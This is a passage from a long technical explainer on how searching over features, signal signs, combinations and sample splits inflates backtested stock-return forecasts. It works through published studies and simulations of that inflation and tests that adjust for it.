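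This protection is real, but their hurdle is high. For a four-feature model, total squared error must fall by at least 9.49 times the error variance. Over 240 months, a market forecast with an R² of 0.5% reduces it by only about 1.2 times the variance. A search that rarely produces a very large false improvement can often produce one as small as this.

The protection also disappears if the researcher adds the penalty back to the scores of larger models. Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, recommend doing this when testing whether extra features have any predictive power, because otherwise the test rarely detects real predictability. The adjustment is reasonable for one model named in advance, but if the researcher picked the subset with the best adjusted score, ten useless features would give an average of 1.9% instead of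 1.1%.

### The effective number of trials

Correlated trials inflate the best score less than the same number of independent trials would, so researchers often replace N with an effective number of trials, the number of independent trials that would inflate it equally. The best of the 1,023 subsets scores 1.1%, which is what the best of about 12 independent three-feature models would score. If the comparison uses five-feature models instead, the effective number is about 10, so it depends partly on the models chosen for comparison.

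Nikolopoulos estimates it from the correlations between the candidates' scores:

N_eff = N² / Σᵢⱼ ρᵢⱼ²

where ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the scores of candidates i and j, and the sum includes each candidate's correlation of 1 with itself. If all N candidates are identical, every term is 1 and N_eff is 1. If they are independent, only N terms are left and N_eff equals N.

This works well when candidates fall into groups of near-copies. He simulated 500 candidates in 100 groups, and N_eff was 107. The best candidate's t-statistic averaged 2.78, compared with predictions of 2.81 using N_eff and 3.27 using all 500.

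The prediction is poor when candidates are only moderately correlated. With all 500 in one group and a correlation of 0.6 between any two, N_eff was 2.8 and the prediction was 1.34, but the winner averaged 2.56. With 25 groups and the same correlation, the winner in Nikolopoulos's table is still 19% above the prediction, although he describes this as a problem only at the extreme, where the search is close to a single noisy group.

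The reason is that each score in such a group has a part shared with all the others and a part of its own. The shared part averages zero and doesn't affect which candidate wins, so if every pair has correlation ρ, the expected maximum is

E[best] ≈ μ + s·√(1 − ρ)·K(N)

This keeps rising as the researcher adds candidates, whereas N_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ², which is 2.8 when ρ is 0.6. With 500 candidates, the best one benefits from as much luck as the best of about 21 independent trials. The formula also understates the luck in the subset search. It gives an N_eff of 3.6 for the 1,023 subsets, which would imply a best R² of about 0.4% instead of 1.1%.

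Nikolopoulos tuned boosted trees on data without predictability, trying 400 combinations of settings. N_eff was only 2.9, yet the winner's t-statistic averaged 2.56 and was nominally significant in 88% of the simulations. He attributes this to the trees' ability to fit noise. But the 500 moderately correlated candidates above had almost the same N_eff and average winning t-statistic without any trees, so the formula's weakness may be enough to explain his result. When he tuned a penalized linear model, N_eff was 1.7 and the winner's t-statistic averaged 1.82 and was nominally significant in 36% of the simulations.

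Turning forecasts into trades can make candidates less alike. Nikolopoulos simulated 1,000 sets of forecasts with a correlation of 0.9 between them. When the strategies traded in proportion to the forecasts, the best strategy's t-statistic averaged 1.82. When they traded only on the strongest forecasts, that average rose to as much as 2.66, because similar forecasts often crossed the threshold for trading on different days. A researcher who uses the correlation between forecasts to estimate the luck in the trading results will therefore underestimate it.

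Automated searches also repeat themselves. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay (2026) had language models propose and revise trading strategies, and found that 100 trials amounted to six to eight effectively independent return series. Such a count is good evidence that a search was redundant, but using it in K(N) instead of the number of trials is risky, because a count that is too low makes the allowance for luck too small. The deflated Sharpe ratio has the same risk, since it uses K(N) to set its hurdle.

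### Running the whole search on data without predictability

A researcher can avoid estimating an effective number by running her entire procedure on artificial returns that nothing can predict. Nikolopoulos proposes an audit of this kind, covering every step from preparing the data to placing the trades. It uses five artificial markets:

- pure noise;
- volatility that switches between calm and turbulent periods;
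- volatility that rises after large moves and fades gradually;
- returns driven by one common factor, with no reward for skill;
- prices that bounce between the bid and the ask, so that recorded returns partly reverse the next day although the underlying value is unpredictable.

In the first stage, the researcher runs the procedure many times in each market and records the chosen strategy's t-statistic in the evaluation period. The procedure fails if the result is too extreme in any market, and the cutoff is stricter because there are five markets. If the procedure passes, she runs it on the real data and measures how far the chosen strategy's t-statistic falls from the selection period to the evaluation period. She compares that gap with the gaps from simulations of the same search. For 1,000 independent strategies, Nikolopoulos finds that luck alone produces a gap above 4.12 1% of the time.

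He tested the first stage on six procedures in four of the markets. One that had access to the next day's return was significant in the evaluation period every time in all four markets. One that bet on reversals looked normal in three markets but was significant every time in the bid–ask market, where it profited from the way prices were recorded. A third picked the best of 100 noise predictors. It was significant at least 99% of the time on the data used for selection, but only 5% to 6% of the time in the evaluation period, about the rate expected by chance.

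So a procedure with badly inflated selection scores can still pass the first stage if it evaluates the winner on separate data. The researcher in the running example has no separate data. If she ran her search on artificial returns and recorded the R² she would have reported each time, the average would be about 1.1%, and she would see the inflation directly. The simulation would also account for the correlations between her real features, which the formulas above ignore.

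The audit is much worse at detecting real predictability. Nikolopoulos simulated ten years of daily returns in which large moves tended to continue the next day. When moves of more than one standard deviation counted as large and 10% of the move carried over, the strategy was significant in the evaluation period in 64% of the simulations. When only moves of more than three standard deviations counted, the rate was 5.6%, compared with the 5% expected from chance, and it rose only to 6.5% when 25% of the move carried over. An insignificant result is therefore weak evidence against a signal that appears rarely.

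He also overstates the real-data examples in his abstract, where he says they confirm that many apparent findings are artifacts of method. They are much weaker evidence of inflation than his simulations. In the first example, a neural network for an S&P 500 fund had no significant excess return on test data to begin with. In the second, the return of a strategy for 25 stock portfolios remained significant after he adjusted it for common risk factors, with a t-statistic of 2.7. In the third, which forecasts volatility, shuffling the dates in cross-validation made almost no difference, with an R² of 0.212 against 0.211.

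### Longer test periods

The effect of luck shrinks with the square root of the number of test months. The table shows the average result of the best-subset search over ten useless features, with 480 training months.

| Test months | Reported R² | R² on new data | Selection optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2.8% | −0.8% | 3.6 points |
| 240 | 1.1% | −0.6% | 1.7 points |
| 960 | 0.3% | −0.3% | 0.6 points |

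Even with 80 years of test data, the inflation is 0.6 points, more than the entire R² of a good market forecast. A longer training period also reduces the inflation, because it brings the false slopes closer to zero, so they affect the model's forecasts less.

### When one feature is real

Suppose one of the ten features has a true R² of 0.5% and the other nine are useless. A model using only the useful feature, chosen in advance, would have an average test R² of 0.3%, because error in estimating the slope lowers R² by 0.2 points. The best-subset search includes that feature only about 65% of the time. The winning subset has an average R² of 1.5% as reported and −0.3% on new data. The reported R² is therefore 1.8 points too high on average, slightly more than when every feature was useless.

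A feature with a weak real signal adds more optimism than a useless one, 0.34 points compared with 0.17. Its slope is further from zero, so the model makes larger bets on it, and luck has a larger effect on the results of larger bets. If the signal were strong enough for the feature to be selected in every test period, its inclusion would no longer depend on luck and it would add no optimism, but market forecasts are far weaker than that.

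There is also an error in the other direction. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) argues that out-of-sample scores systematically understate how predictable returns are, because a model can't fully learn the true relationship from a finite sample. In this example, the real feature's 0.5% becomes 0.3% for that reason. This doesn't justify an inflated score, because an investor has to use the estimated slopes. The relevant figure is therefore what the fitted model will achieve on new data, and the search has made that figure negative.

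### Many stocks that move together

The same formulas work for a panel of stocks after an adjustment for how closely the stocks move together. Suppose that there are M stocks each month, and that c is the average correlation between two stocks in the product of feature and return surprise. The panel then has the information of about

g = M / (1 + (M − 1)c)

independent stocks a month. If the same g applies to the training and test periods, it divides every R² in the calculations above, including the penalty and the luck.

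When features and return surprises are independent of each other, c is roughly the correlation of the feature between stocks times the correlation of their returns. With 500 stocks, a feature correlation of 0.2 and a return correlation of 0.25, c is 0.05 and g is about 19. The best of 1,000 independent three-feature models would then average an R² of about 0.14% instead of 2.7%. A macroeconomic feature such as the interest rate has the same value for every stock, so c is 0.25, g is 4, and the best score averages about 0.7%.

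The 0.14% inflation could account for much of a typical stock-level result, even though it is small compared with the figures for an index. The results for Barendse and Cheng's nine stock-level models range from 0.07% to 0.33%.

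## Why combining several selected features inflates scores further

In the running example, the winning subset's R² adds up the luck of about four features. The same thing happens on a larger scale in stock picking, where investors routinely combine several features into one score. The index provider MSCI chooses stocks for its Quality Index by return on equity, stability of earnings growth and low debt. Academics have published scores that combine nine, 21 or 24 features.

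### Keeping the best signals and choosing their signs

In *Backtesting Strategies Based on Multiple Signals*, Novy-Marx (2015) separates two biases in backtests of strategies that combine several signals, his term for features used to pick stocks. Selection bias comes from keeping only the best-performing signals, as in the searches above. What he calls overfitting bias comes from using past returns to decide whether a high value of a signal means "buy" or "sell".

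A researcher who chooses each signal's sign by its past returns biases the backtest, even if she keeps every signal she tries. A useless signal loses money in about half of all backtests. If she reverses the losers, every signal in her list shows a past profit. Averaging the signals cancels much of the noise in their returns but keeps their average gain, so the combination looks more reliable than any single signal. Giving more weight to the signals that performed best inflates the result further.

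### The t-statistic of the best k of n signals

Suppose each of n signals defines a strategy that buys stocks with high values of the signal and sells short those with low values. Let tᵢ be the t-statistic of strategy i, which is its average return divided by the standard error of that average. Novy-Marx assumes that the strategies' returns are uncorrelated and equally volatile. Adding k signals together is then equivalent to dividing the money equally among k strategies. The average return is the mean of the k average returns, but the standard error is smaller by a factor of √k. If the researcher chooses every sign so that the strategy made money, and keeps the k strongest signals, the combination has

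t (equal weights) = (|t|₍₁₎ + |t|₍₂₎ + … + |t|₍ₖ₎) / √k

where |t|₍₁₎ is the largest absolute t-statistic, |t|₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. This is √k times the average of the k values. If she instead weights each signal by its own t-statistic, the formula becomes

t (weighted by strength) = √(t²₍₁₎ + t²₍₂₎ + … + t²₍ₖ₎)

As an example, take five useless signals with t-statistics of 0.4, −1.6, 0.9, −0.2 and 1.3. None is close to the usual threshold of 1.96. If she had fixed the signs in advance and combined all five equally, the result would be 0.8/√5, or 0.36. If she reverses the two losing signals and combines the best k of the five, she gets:

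| Signals combined | Equal weights | Weighted by strength |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Best 2 | 2.05 | 2.06 |
| Best 3 | 2.19 | 2.25 |
| Best 4 | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| All 5 | 1.97 | 2.29 |

Every combination of two or more signals has a t-statistic above 1.96. With equal weights, the t-statistic peaks at three signals. Adding another signal raises it only if that signal's own t-statistic is more than about half the average of those already included, and the fourth signal's 0.4 is less than half of the first three signals' average of 1.27. When signals are weighted by strength, adding one never lowers the combined t-statistic, because a weak signal gets little weight.

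The absolute t-statistic of a useless signal averages 0.80, so combining k of them with signs chosen this way gives an average t-statistic of 0.80√k, or 2.5 for ten signals, even though the researcher discarded none. If she starts with twice as many signals and keeps the better half, the average rises nearly 60%, to about 1.27√k. Novy-Marx shows that keeping roughly half maximizes the t-statistic of an equally weighted combination of useless signals. He therefore suggests being suspicious of a published combination in which every signal worked well, because the researcher may have discarded the ones that didn't.

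### Random signals on real stocks

Novy-Marx tested this on US stocks from July 1993 to the end of 2014. Every June he drew a random number for each stock and used it as a signal. The strategy bought stocks with numbers above the median and shorted those below it, weighting each stock in proportion to its market value and its number's distance from the median. He repeated this for 10,000 sets of signals. The signals were random, so they could not predict returns, but the returns were real and included extreme months and changes in volatility.

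In one test, he drew 100 signals per set and deliberately combined mediocre ones. Combining two signals with t-statistics of about 1.5, or five with t-statistics of about 1, gave an average combined t-statistic above 1.96. He also combined the best signals, as a researcher would. When he kept the best three of six, more than half of the combinations had a t-statistic above 2.

A researcher who wants only a 5% chance of being fooled needs a higher threshold than 1.96. Novy-Marx reports that the 5% critical value is almost 4 for the best three of ten signals, almost 5 for the best three of 20 and almost 7 for the best seven of 100. The figure for three of 20 looks too high. His formula implies 4.1. He says the formula gives values about 7% below the simulated ones when only one of the two biases is present, and the same gap here would make the figure about 4.4. Novy-Marx (2016), in *Testing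 strategies based on multiple signals*, repeated the experiment with 100,000 sets over 1995–2014, ignoring market value, and found a critical value just above 4. A t-statistic of 3.5, which would normally be strong evidence, is below all of these values for the best three of 20.

Even with equal weights, choosing the signals' signs raises the critical value more than reporting only the best signal. For five signals, the formulas give a critical value of about 2.6 when the researcher reports the single best, 2.8 when she chooses the signs and combines all five equally, and 3.3 when she chooses the signs and weights the signals by strength.

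### The equivalent number of single signals

Novy-Marx also calculates how many useless signals a researcher would have to try, reporting only the best one, for the 5% critical value to be as high as it is when several signals are combined. The table gives his 2015 results for equally weighted signals.

| Signals tried | Best 2 combined | Best 3 combined | Best 5 combined | Best 10 combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
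| 10 | 57 | 164 | 426 | 141 |
| 20 | 227 | 1,250 | 12,000 | 113,000 |
| 50 | 1,360 | 17,500 | 900,000 | 503 million |
| 100 | 5,220 | 128,000 | 23.3 million | 285 billion |

A combination of the best three of 20 signals needs the same critical value as the single best of 1,250 signals. The equivalent number falls to 141 when a researcher combines all of ten candidate signals, because equal weights force her to include the weak ones.

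He summarizes the pattern as a rule that the best k of n signals are almost as biased as the single best of nᵏ. The rule is loose. For three of 20 it gives 8,000, more than six times the number in his table. The number of ways to choose k signals from n is usually closer. It is 1,140 for three from 20 and 161,700 for three from 100. The 2016 version gives an argument that the equivalent number should be of this order.

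These figures are consistent with the earlier finding that overlapping trials inflate the score less than the same number of independent ones. Picking the three strongest signals and choosing their signs gives the same result as trying all 1,140 groups of three with every combination of signs. That makes 4,560 trials if a strategy and its exact reverse count as one, and they inflate the score as much as 1,250 independent trials would.

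The equivalence applies to the 5% critical value, and the effect on the average t-statistic is less extreme. Combining the best three of 20 useless signals gives a t-statistic of 3.15 on average, about the same as picking the single best of 370. The combined t-statistic is very high more often because it varies more from one search to another than the maximum of a long list does.

### The largest R² from k of m features

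Researchers who forecast a market index usually report a regression's R² instead of a strategy's t-statistic. Foster, Smith and Whaley (1997), in *Assessing Goodness-of-Fit of Asset Pricing Models*, studied the highest R² a researcher can get by choosing k of m candidate features to predict returns. They show how to raise the critical R² to account for the search.

For features that are uncorrelated, this is nearly the same problem as weighting signals by strength, because a regression chooses both the signs and the sizes of its slopes. When a researcher fits and scores the regression on the same T months, each feature adds about t²/T to the R². The highest R² from k features is therefore about

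R² ≈ (t²₍₁₎ + t²₍₂₎ + … + t²₍ₖ₎) / T

Dividing the square of Novy-Marx's critical value for strength-weighted signals by T gives an approximate 5% critical R² for a regression with three useless features:

| How the researcher chose the three features | 240 months | 720 months |
|---|---|---|
| Named in advance | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Best 3 of 10 | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| Best 3 of 20 | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| Best 3 of 100 | 10.9% | 3.6% |

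Even with 60 years of data, 5% of searches through ten useless features would give an R² above 1.9%. That is more than four times the out-of-sample R² Campbell and Thompson found for the smoothed earnings-price ratio.

Ferson, Sarkissian and Simin (2002), in *Spurious Regressions in Financial Economics?*, simulated a researcher who keeps only the feature with the highest R². They modelled their artificial features on 500 economic series chosen at random from 10,866. At the same sample sizes, their critical values closely matched those of Foster and colleagues. With 66 months of unpredictable returns, the critical t-statistic was 2.3 for a single feature and 5.2 for the best of 250. With ordinary standard errors, the critical value for the best of 250 would be only about 3.9. Most of the difference probably arises because Ferson and colleagues used standard errors that allow for correlation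 over time, and these can be erratic in short samples.

They also found that a search inflates scores more when the true expected return changes slowly. A slow-moving but irrelevant feature can then move with the expected return by chance, and a search for the highest R² tends to select such features. With 66 months of data, the critical t-statistic for the best of 250 features rose from 5.2 to 6.3 when 15% of the variance of returns was truly predictable, and the increase was even larger with 824 months. They conclude that if researchers had searched only ten candidates, the results for all 13 standard predictors they reviewed could be due to chance. This assumes, however, that 10% of the variance of monthly returns is truly predictable, far more than the uninflated values reported earlier. When they set the predictable share at 1% or less, the distortion from slow-moving features was small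 unless the expected return was extremely persistent.

Later work extends the same idea to much longer lists of features. *Are Discoveries Spurious?* (2015) derives the distribution of the highest correlation that any combination of s features chosen from p can reach with an unrelated outcome. If a fitted model's correlation with the outcome is below the 95th percentile of this distribution, a search through pure noise would often produce one as high. One of the paper's examples is a fitted correlation of 0.90, which would normally seem conclusive but still has to be checked against chance.

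### When signs and weights come from the training period

Novy-Marx and Foster et al. both study scores on the data used for selection, so their results don't apply to a test set that played no part in building the model. But once a researcher uses a test set to pick features, it becomes selection data, and the same biases apply to whatever she chose with it.

The researcher in the running example makes fewer decisions on the test data than Novy-Marx's researcher does. She estimates her slopes on the training months, so the test returns affect only whether she includes a feature, not its sign or weight. If she fitted all ten useless features on the 240 test months, their average R² there would be about 4.2%. With slopes from the training months, the average test R² is −2.1%, and choosing the best subset by test score raises it to 1.1%.

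The same comparison for 20 useless stock-picking signals gives these average test t-statistics for equally weighted combinations:

| Signals kept for their test performance | Signs fixed on training data | Signs chosen on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 1.87 | 2.17 |
| Best 3 | 2.54 | 3.15 |
| Best 10 | 2.43 | 3.96 |
| All 20 | 0 | 3.57 |

Fixing the signs on training data removes the bias when she keeps all 20 signals, because the test returns then affect neither the choice of signals nor their signs. When she keeps only the best three, it removes less than a fifth of the inflation. The average is still 2.54, so most such combinations would look significant on a test set that had no influence on the signs.

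A researcher can also leak test data through the features' signs without realizing it. Before splitting the data, she might plot each feature against returns over the full sample and reverse some of them so that high values go with high returns. With 480 training months and 240 test months, a useless feature's full-sample sign agrees with its test-period sign about 70% of the time. An equally weighted combination of ten such features would have an average test t-statistic of about 1.5, even if she discarded none of them and never looked at a test score.

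### Signals with independent support

Combining signals can still be worthwhile. If four uncorrelated strategies each have a true Sharpe ratio of 0.3, an equal mixture of them has a ratio of 0.6. Combining k signals raises the Sharpe ratio by the same factor of √k whether it comes from skill or luck, so a good backtest of the combination can't be used to distinguish the two. Novy-Marx advises combining signals that one already has reason to believe in, and advises against treating the combination's good backtest as a reason to believe in them. He recommends testing what each signal adds to the others, and in the 2016 version he also recommends a stricter threshold when there are more signals (a Bonferroni correction).

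A published economic explanation may not be a good enough reason to believe in a signal. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2024), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, searched 29,000 accounting ratios for t-statistics above 2 and compared the results with signals from academic journals. In both groups, about half of the predictability remained after the original sample period. Published signals with a risk-based explanation did worse in later data than the other signals. Since some predictability remained, signals found by searching are not all noise, and a combination of them may have real predictive skill even though its backtest exaggerates it.

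## Evidence from stock-return forecasts

The calculations so far mostly assumed that the features were useless. With real features, nobody knows a model's true skill, so researchers estimate the inflation indirectly. Some have rerun whole searches with random features or with past data only, and others have compared backtests with later performance.

### Every regression on three data sets

Cooper and Gulen (2006), in *Is Time-Series-Based Predictability Evident in Real Time?*, tried to reproduce the search that finance researchers may have carried out collectively over several decades. They used data from three earlier studies of market returns to test every combination of features with several training-window lengths. One data set has quarterly returns on the S&P 500 and another has monthly returns. The third has monthly dollar returns on the stock markets of 13 countries. The features,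 all reported as predictors in earlier papers, include dividend yields, interest rates and inflation.

Cooper and Gulen evaluated each specification (one combination of features, window and market) walk-forward. The simulated investor held the stock index when the forecast excess return was positive, and Treasury bills otherwise. They then applied four tests at the 5% level:

- whether actual returns rose with the forecasts (forecast slope);
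- whether the strategy earned more than its exposure to the market explains (Jensen's alpha);
- whether it still did so after allowing for exposure to small and cheap stocks (three-factor alpha);
- whether it tended to hold stocks when they beat bills and bills when they didn't (market timing).

The table gives the share of specifications that passed each test.

| Data and test period | Features | Specifications | Forecast slope | Jensen's alpha | Three-factor alpha | Market timing |
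|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, quarterly, 1973–1998 | 7 | 508 | 21.5% | 11.4% | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| US, monthly, 1964–1992 | 9 | 1,533 | 60.6% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 78.2% |
| 13 countries, monthly, 1980–1995 | 10 | 39,897 | 1.0% | 2.4% | 2.1% | 4.9% |

The international pass rates are no higher than chance would produce. In each of the 13 countries, Cooper and Gulen still found at least one specification that beat the market, which isn't surprising because they tried 3,069 per country. In the monthly US data, more than half of the specifications passed. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the specifications reuse the same nine features, so their chance successes tend to occur together.

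Small changes to the features or the window had a large effect on returns. In the quarterly data, the best specification used a measure of consumption relative to wealth and a measure of short-term interest rates, with a ten-year window. It turned $1 into $40.03, while holding the index throughout turned $1 into $18.99. With a 15-year window, the same two features produced $30.43. Adding the dividend yield reduced the result to between $13.81 and $28.55, depending on the window. In the monthly data, the best specification produced $84.25 with an expanding window and $22.02 with a five-year one. Economic theory offers little guidance on which window or features to use, and the successful specifications differed in both.

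### The same search with random features

Cooper and Gulen then repeated the search on the actual returns, replacing the real features with an equal number of series of random numbers. They ran every specification and expressed the best result as a percentage of the best result with real features. They did this 100 times for each data set, keeping a running record of the best random result. The ranges below cover the four measures above and the investor's final wealth. France represents the international data because its real features gave average results.

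| Data | After one random search | After more random searches |
|---|---|---|
| US, quarterly | 56–93% | at least 100% on every measure after 10 |
| US, monthly | 39–92% | 65–96% after 15 |
| France, monthly | 40–95% | 100–111% after 15 |

So a single search through meaningless numbers reached roughly 40% to 95% of the best real result. The upper figures make the real features look worse than they are. In the monthly US data and in France, they come from the market-timing measure, on which a forecast with no skill scores 1. The most profitable specification in the quarterly data scored 1.15, so a forecast with no skill would score 87% as much. Final wealth has a similar problem, since holding the index would have produced 47% of the best quarterly result. The forecast slope is a better guide because it averages about zero without skill. On that measure, one random search reached 39% of the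 best real result in the monthly US data and 40% in France.

Researchers kept these features because they had worked, so the real results also benefit from earlier searches that nobody counted, and a single random search is not a fair comparison. In the quarterly data, three random searches were enough to beat the best real forecast slope. In the monthly US data, the random features still fell short after 15 searches, and Cooper and Gulen conclude that some of that predictability, perhaps 3% to 35% depending on the measure, may be more than luck.

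The success of similar models is weaker support for a model than it seems, though researchers often cite it as a defense. In the quarterly data, 14 random searches were enough for the 20 best random specifications to match the average of the 20 best real ones. A researcher who adds or drops a feature and still gets a good result may be seeing the same luck again.

### Choosing with past data only

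Cooper and Gulen then tested whether an investor could have identified the good specifications in advance. At each date, they picked the specification that would have made the most money per period within its own training window. They used it for one forecast, then chose again a period later. (This is a form of nested validation, which the next section covers.) The table shows what $1 became by the end of the test period.

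| Strategy | US, quarterly | US, monthly | 13 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | $18.99 | $17.55 | $8.70 |
| Best specification in hindsight | $40.03 | $84.25 | – |
| Chosen from past data, no trading costs | $17.08 | $35.22 | $8.92 |
| Chosen from past data, 0.1% cost per trade | $16.53 | $14.44 | $9.54 |
| Chosen from past data, 0.3% cost per trade | $9.95 | $10.92 | $6.91 |
| Chosen from past data, 0.5% cost per trade | $16.94 | $12.03 | $5.63 |

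Significant predictability disappeared in the quarterly and international data even without trading costs, but survived in the monthly US data. There, the strategy earned 1.07% a month, compared with 0.92% for the index, and took less risk, so its monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.19, compared with 0.09. All four tests were significant. With a cost of 0.1% per trade, the Sharpe ratio fell to 0.10, and the market-timing test remained significant but the forecast slope and both alphas did not.

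Trading costs alone don't explain the lost profit. The average return fell by 0.25 percentage points a month, while an investor who switched between stocks and bills every month would pay only 0.1 points. Most of the fall must have come from changes in the investor's choices. Cooper and Gulen also built the cost into the selection, so the investor picked different specifications and held stocks only when the forecast exceeded the cost. The quarterly results are just as erratic, with a higher final wealth at a cost of 0.5% than at 0.3%. The one surviving result therefore depended heavily on details of the selection rule.

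The other two data sets also leave open the possibility that returns were predictable. In the quarterly data, the strategy chosen from past data had a Jensen's alpha of 0.44% a quarter, compared with 1.14% for the best specification in hindsight. An extra 0.44% a quarter would be valuable to an investor, but 99 quarters are too few to distinguish it from zero. Choosing the specification with the highest profit in the training window can also lead to overfitting, so a better selection rule might have performed better with the same features.

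Cooper and Gulen still had to make other choices in advance, including the trading rule and the set of features. They list 12 such choices and test only a few. In another experiment, they chose features by standard statistical criteria and let past data decide both the criterion and the window. Only one of the 13 countries, France, then had significant alphas. With 13 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 49%.

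### How a published feature list carries test returns

Test returns can influence a model through its list of candidate features, even when the researcher selects from that list using only past data. Suppose a researcher trains a model on returns up to 1986 and tests it on returns from 1987 onward. Her list includes a feature from a paper published in 2005, based on data from 1963 to 2003. She estimates every coefficient from returns up to 1986, but the feature is on her list partly because it predicted returns during the test period.

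This has the same effect as the full-sample correlation screen described earlier, except that other people did the screening. In the running example, suppose journals publish a feature only if its t-statistic over all 720 months is above 2 in absolute value. A useless feature that passes has an expected test R² of about 0.45%, compared with −0.2% for an unscreened one. On new months, its R² would average about −0.9%, because its estimated slope is usually farther from zero than an unscreened feature's.

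Cooper and Gulen show how closely full-sample fit and walk-forward performance can agree. They picked the regression with the highest R² over the whole monthly US sample, then tested it walk-forward on the same data. With an expanding window, it ranked second of 1,533 specifications by Jensen's alpha. With shorter windows, it ranked in the middle or lower. In the quarterly data, the regression with the best full-sample fit was always in the top 7%. These results show that passing a walk-forward test adds little evidence once someone has chosen the features on the full sample. They don't show that the features are useless, because a model with real skill would also do well on both measures.

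### Machine learning with and without a curated list

Li and colleagues measured how much a curated list of signals helps machine-learning models that forecast individual stocks. They generated signals mechanically by applying 76 standard transformations, such as ratios and growth rates, to 240 accounting items. Boosted trees did much worse with these signals than in earlier studies. To check that their own programming wasn't the cause, they ran the same methods on two lists of published signals. The table gives annual Sharpe ratios for 1987–2019, before trading costs.

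| Signals | Method | Stocks weighted equally | Stocks weighted by market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,113 mechanical | Boosted trees | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| 94 published | Boosted trees | 2.35 | 0.72 |
| 207 published | Boosted trees | 3.64 | 1.25 |
| 18,113 mechanical | Ranking by past performance | 1.60 | 1.17 |

The trees did at least as well with published signals as in earlier studies, so the gap comes mainly from the inputs. But the lists differ in more than hindsight. Li and colleagues forecast annual returns from the mechanical signals and monthly returns from the published ones. The mechanical signals also come only from annual accounts, whereas published lists usually include recent price movements, which can matter a great deal. When Li and colleagues gave the trees only past monthly returns, leaving out the latest month, the equally weighted Sharpe ratio was 1.04. Adding the latest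 month raised it to 1.77.

Trading costs narrow the gap further. Strategies based on past returns had a turnover of more than 100% a month and lost money after costs. The strategy based on mechanical accounting signals had a turnover of 14% a month and earned 0.73% a month after costs when its stocks were equally weighted. A Sharpe ratio of 3.64 before costs is therefore a poor guide to an investor's return after costs.

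The last row of the table is the best evidence that hindsight isn't essential. Each year, Li and colleagues turned every mechanical signal into a long-short strategy and ranked the strategies by the t-statistics of their past risk-adjusted returns. They bought the top tenth and sold the bottom tenth short. Choosing from thousands of strategies by past performance inflates a backtest over the same years, but the returns in the table come from later years. When stocks are weighted by market value, the rule nearly matches the trees that used 207 published signals. Some of the mechanical signals must therefore have had lasting predictive power.

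Even this result involves some hindsight. Li and colleagues added the rule at a referee's suggestion, adapting it from a 2017 paper by Yan and Zheng, who had already found that it worked on a similar set of signals. Li and colleagues also point out that investors in the 1980s and 1990s may not have had the computing power or algorithms to run the study's machine-learning models.

A list of signals compiled with hindsight can overstate performance in two ways. Some signals may have worked only by luck, and those will fail on new data. Others may have been real but unknown to investors in 1987, so their test returns exaggerate what anyone could have earned in the 1990s, though not necessarily what someone with the list today will earn. Li and colleagues cite an estimate that publication bias accounts for only about 12% of published signals' returns. If that estimate is right, luck explains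 only a small part of the gap in the table, and most of the gap comes from knowing which real signals to use, along with the differences in horizon and trading.

### Searching for a good split date

A researcher can fix the features and still choose the date on which the test period begins. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, worked out how much this freedom is worth. They compared a benchmark with a regression that adds one useless feature, refitted each month. Let ρ be the fraction of the sample before the first forecast. If the errors have constant variance, the reduction in total squared error, divided by that variance, behaves in large samples like

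√(1 − ρ)·(Z₁² − Z₂²) + ln ρ

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The first term is luck and averages zero. The second is negative and is the average cost of estimating the useless slope.

This formula gives a valid test when the split date is fixed in advance. Hansen and Timmermann then simulated a researcher who tries every split that leaves between 10% and 90% of the data for training and reports the most favourable one. The table shows how often she would find false evidence of predictability.

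| Nominal significance level | One added feature | Five added features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 15% | 22% |
| 10% | 25% | 38% |

False discoveries are most common when the test period is short. Trying only the splits that leave the last 10% to 20% of the data for testing doubles the 5% false-positive rate. Real predictability is easier to detect with an early split, which leaves a longer test period. A positive result that appears only in a short, recent test period is therefore more likely to be luck than one that appears with an early split.

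To keep the true error rate at 5% with one added feature, the smallest p-value over all the splits must be below 1.3%. For three or more added features, Hansen and Timmermann put the cutoff below 0.1%, but this seems to be a mistake. Their own simulations give a false-discovery rate of 5.5% at the 1% level with five features, so the cutoff should be only slightly below 1%.

The correction was applied to monthly S&P 500 returns from 1926 to 2010. Across possible start dates for the test period, the smallest p-value for the default spread, the extra yield on riskier corporate bonds, was 3.4%. The spread looked useful when the test period began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, but not when it began after the mid-1970s. The correction raised its p-value above 10%. The dividend yield's smallest p-value was below 0.1%, and it remained significant after the correction. However, the correction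 covers only the search over dates, and researchers had singled out the dividend yield long before, using much of the same data.

### The case for using the whole sample

Demanding stricter out-of-sample tests may not solve this problem. Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argue that economists already trust such tests too much. An ordinary t-test on the full sample accounts for the slope being estimated, so a useless feature chosen in advance passes a 5% test only 5% of the time. Searching over features makes both this test and a walk-forward test unreliable.

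If both kinds of test need the same correction for searching, the better test is the one that detects real predictability more often. A test that uses only part of the data detects it less often. In the running example, a one-sided 5% test on all 720 months would detect a feature with a true R² of 0.5% about 60% of the time. The same test on the last 240 months would detect it about 29% of the time, so even a feature this good would probably fail on the test set.

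Inoue and Kilian compared the tests in simulations with a slowly changing feature, varying the strength of the effect and the split date. When the researcher knew in advance which sign the slope should have, the full-sample t-test beat every out-of-sample test in every case. This one-sided test also beat them every time when the researcher picked the better of two candidate features and used corrected critical values. When the sign was unknown, the full-sample test beat tests with a single split but did not always beat walk-forward tests.

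They also dispute that out-of-sample tests are safer when relationships change over time. If a feature works for only part of the sample, a full-sample test will usually detect it given enough data, whereas an out-of-sample test may miss it. The exception they give is a slope that reverses sign halfway through the sample, so the two halves cancel out.

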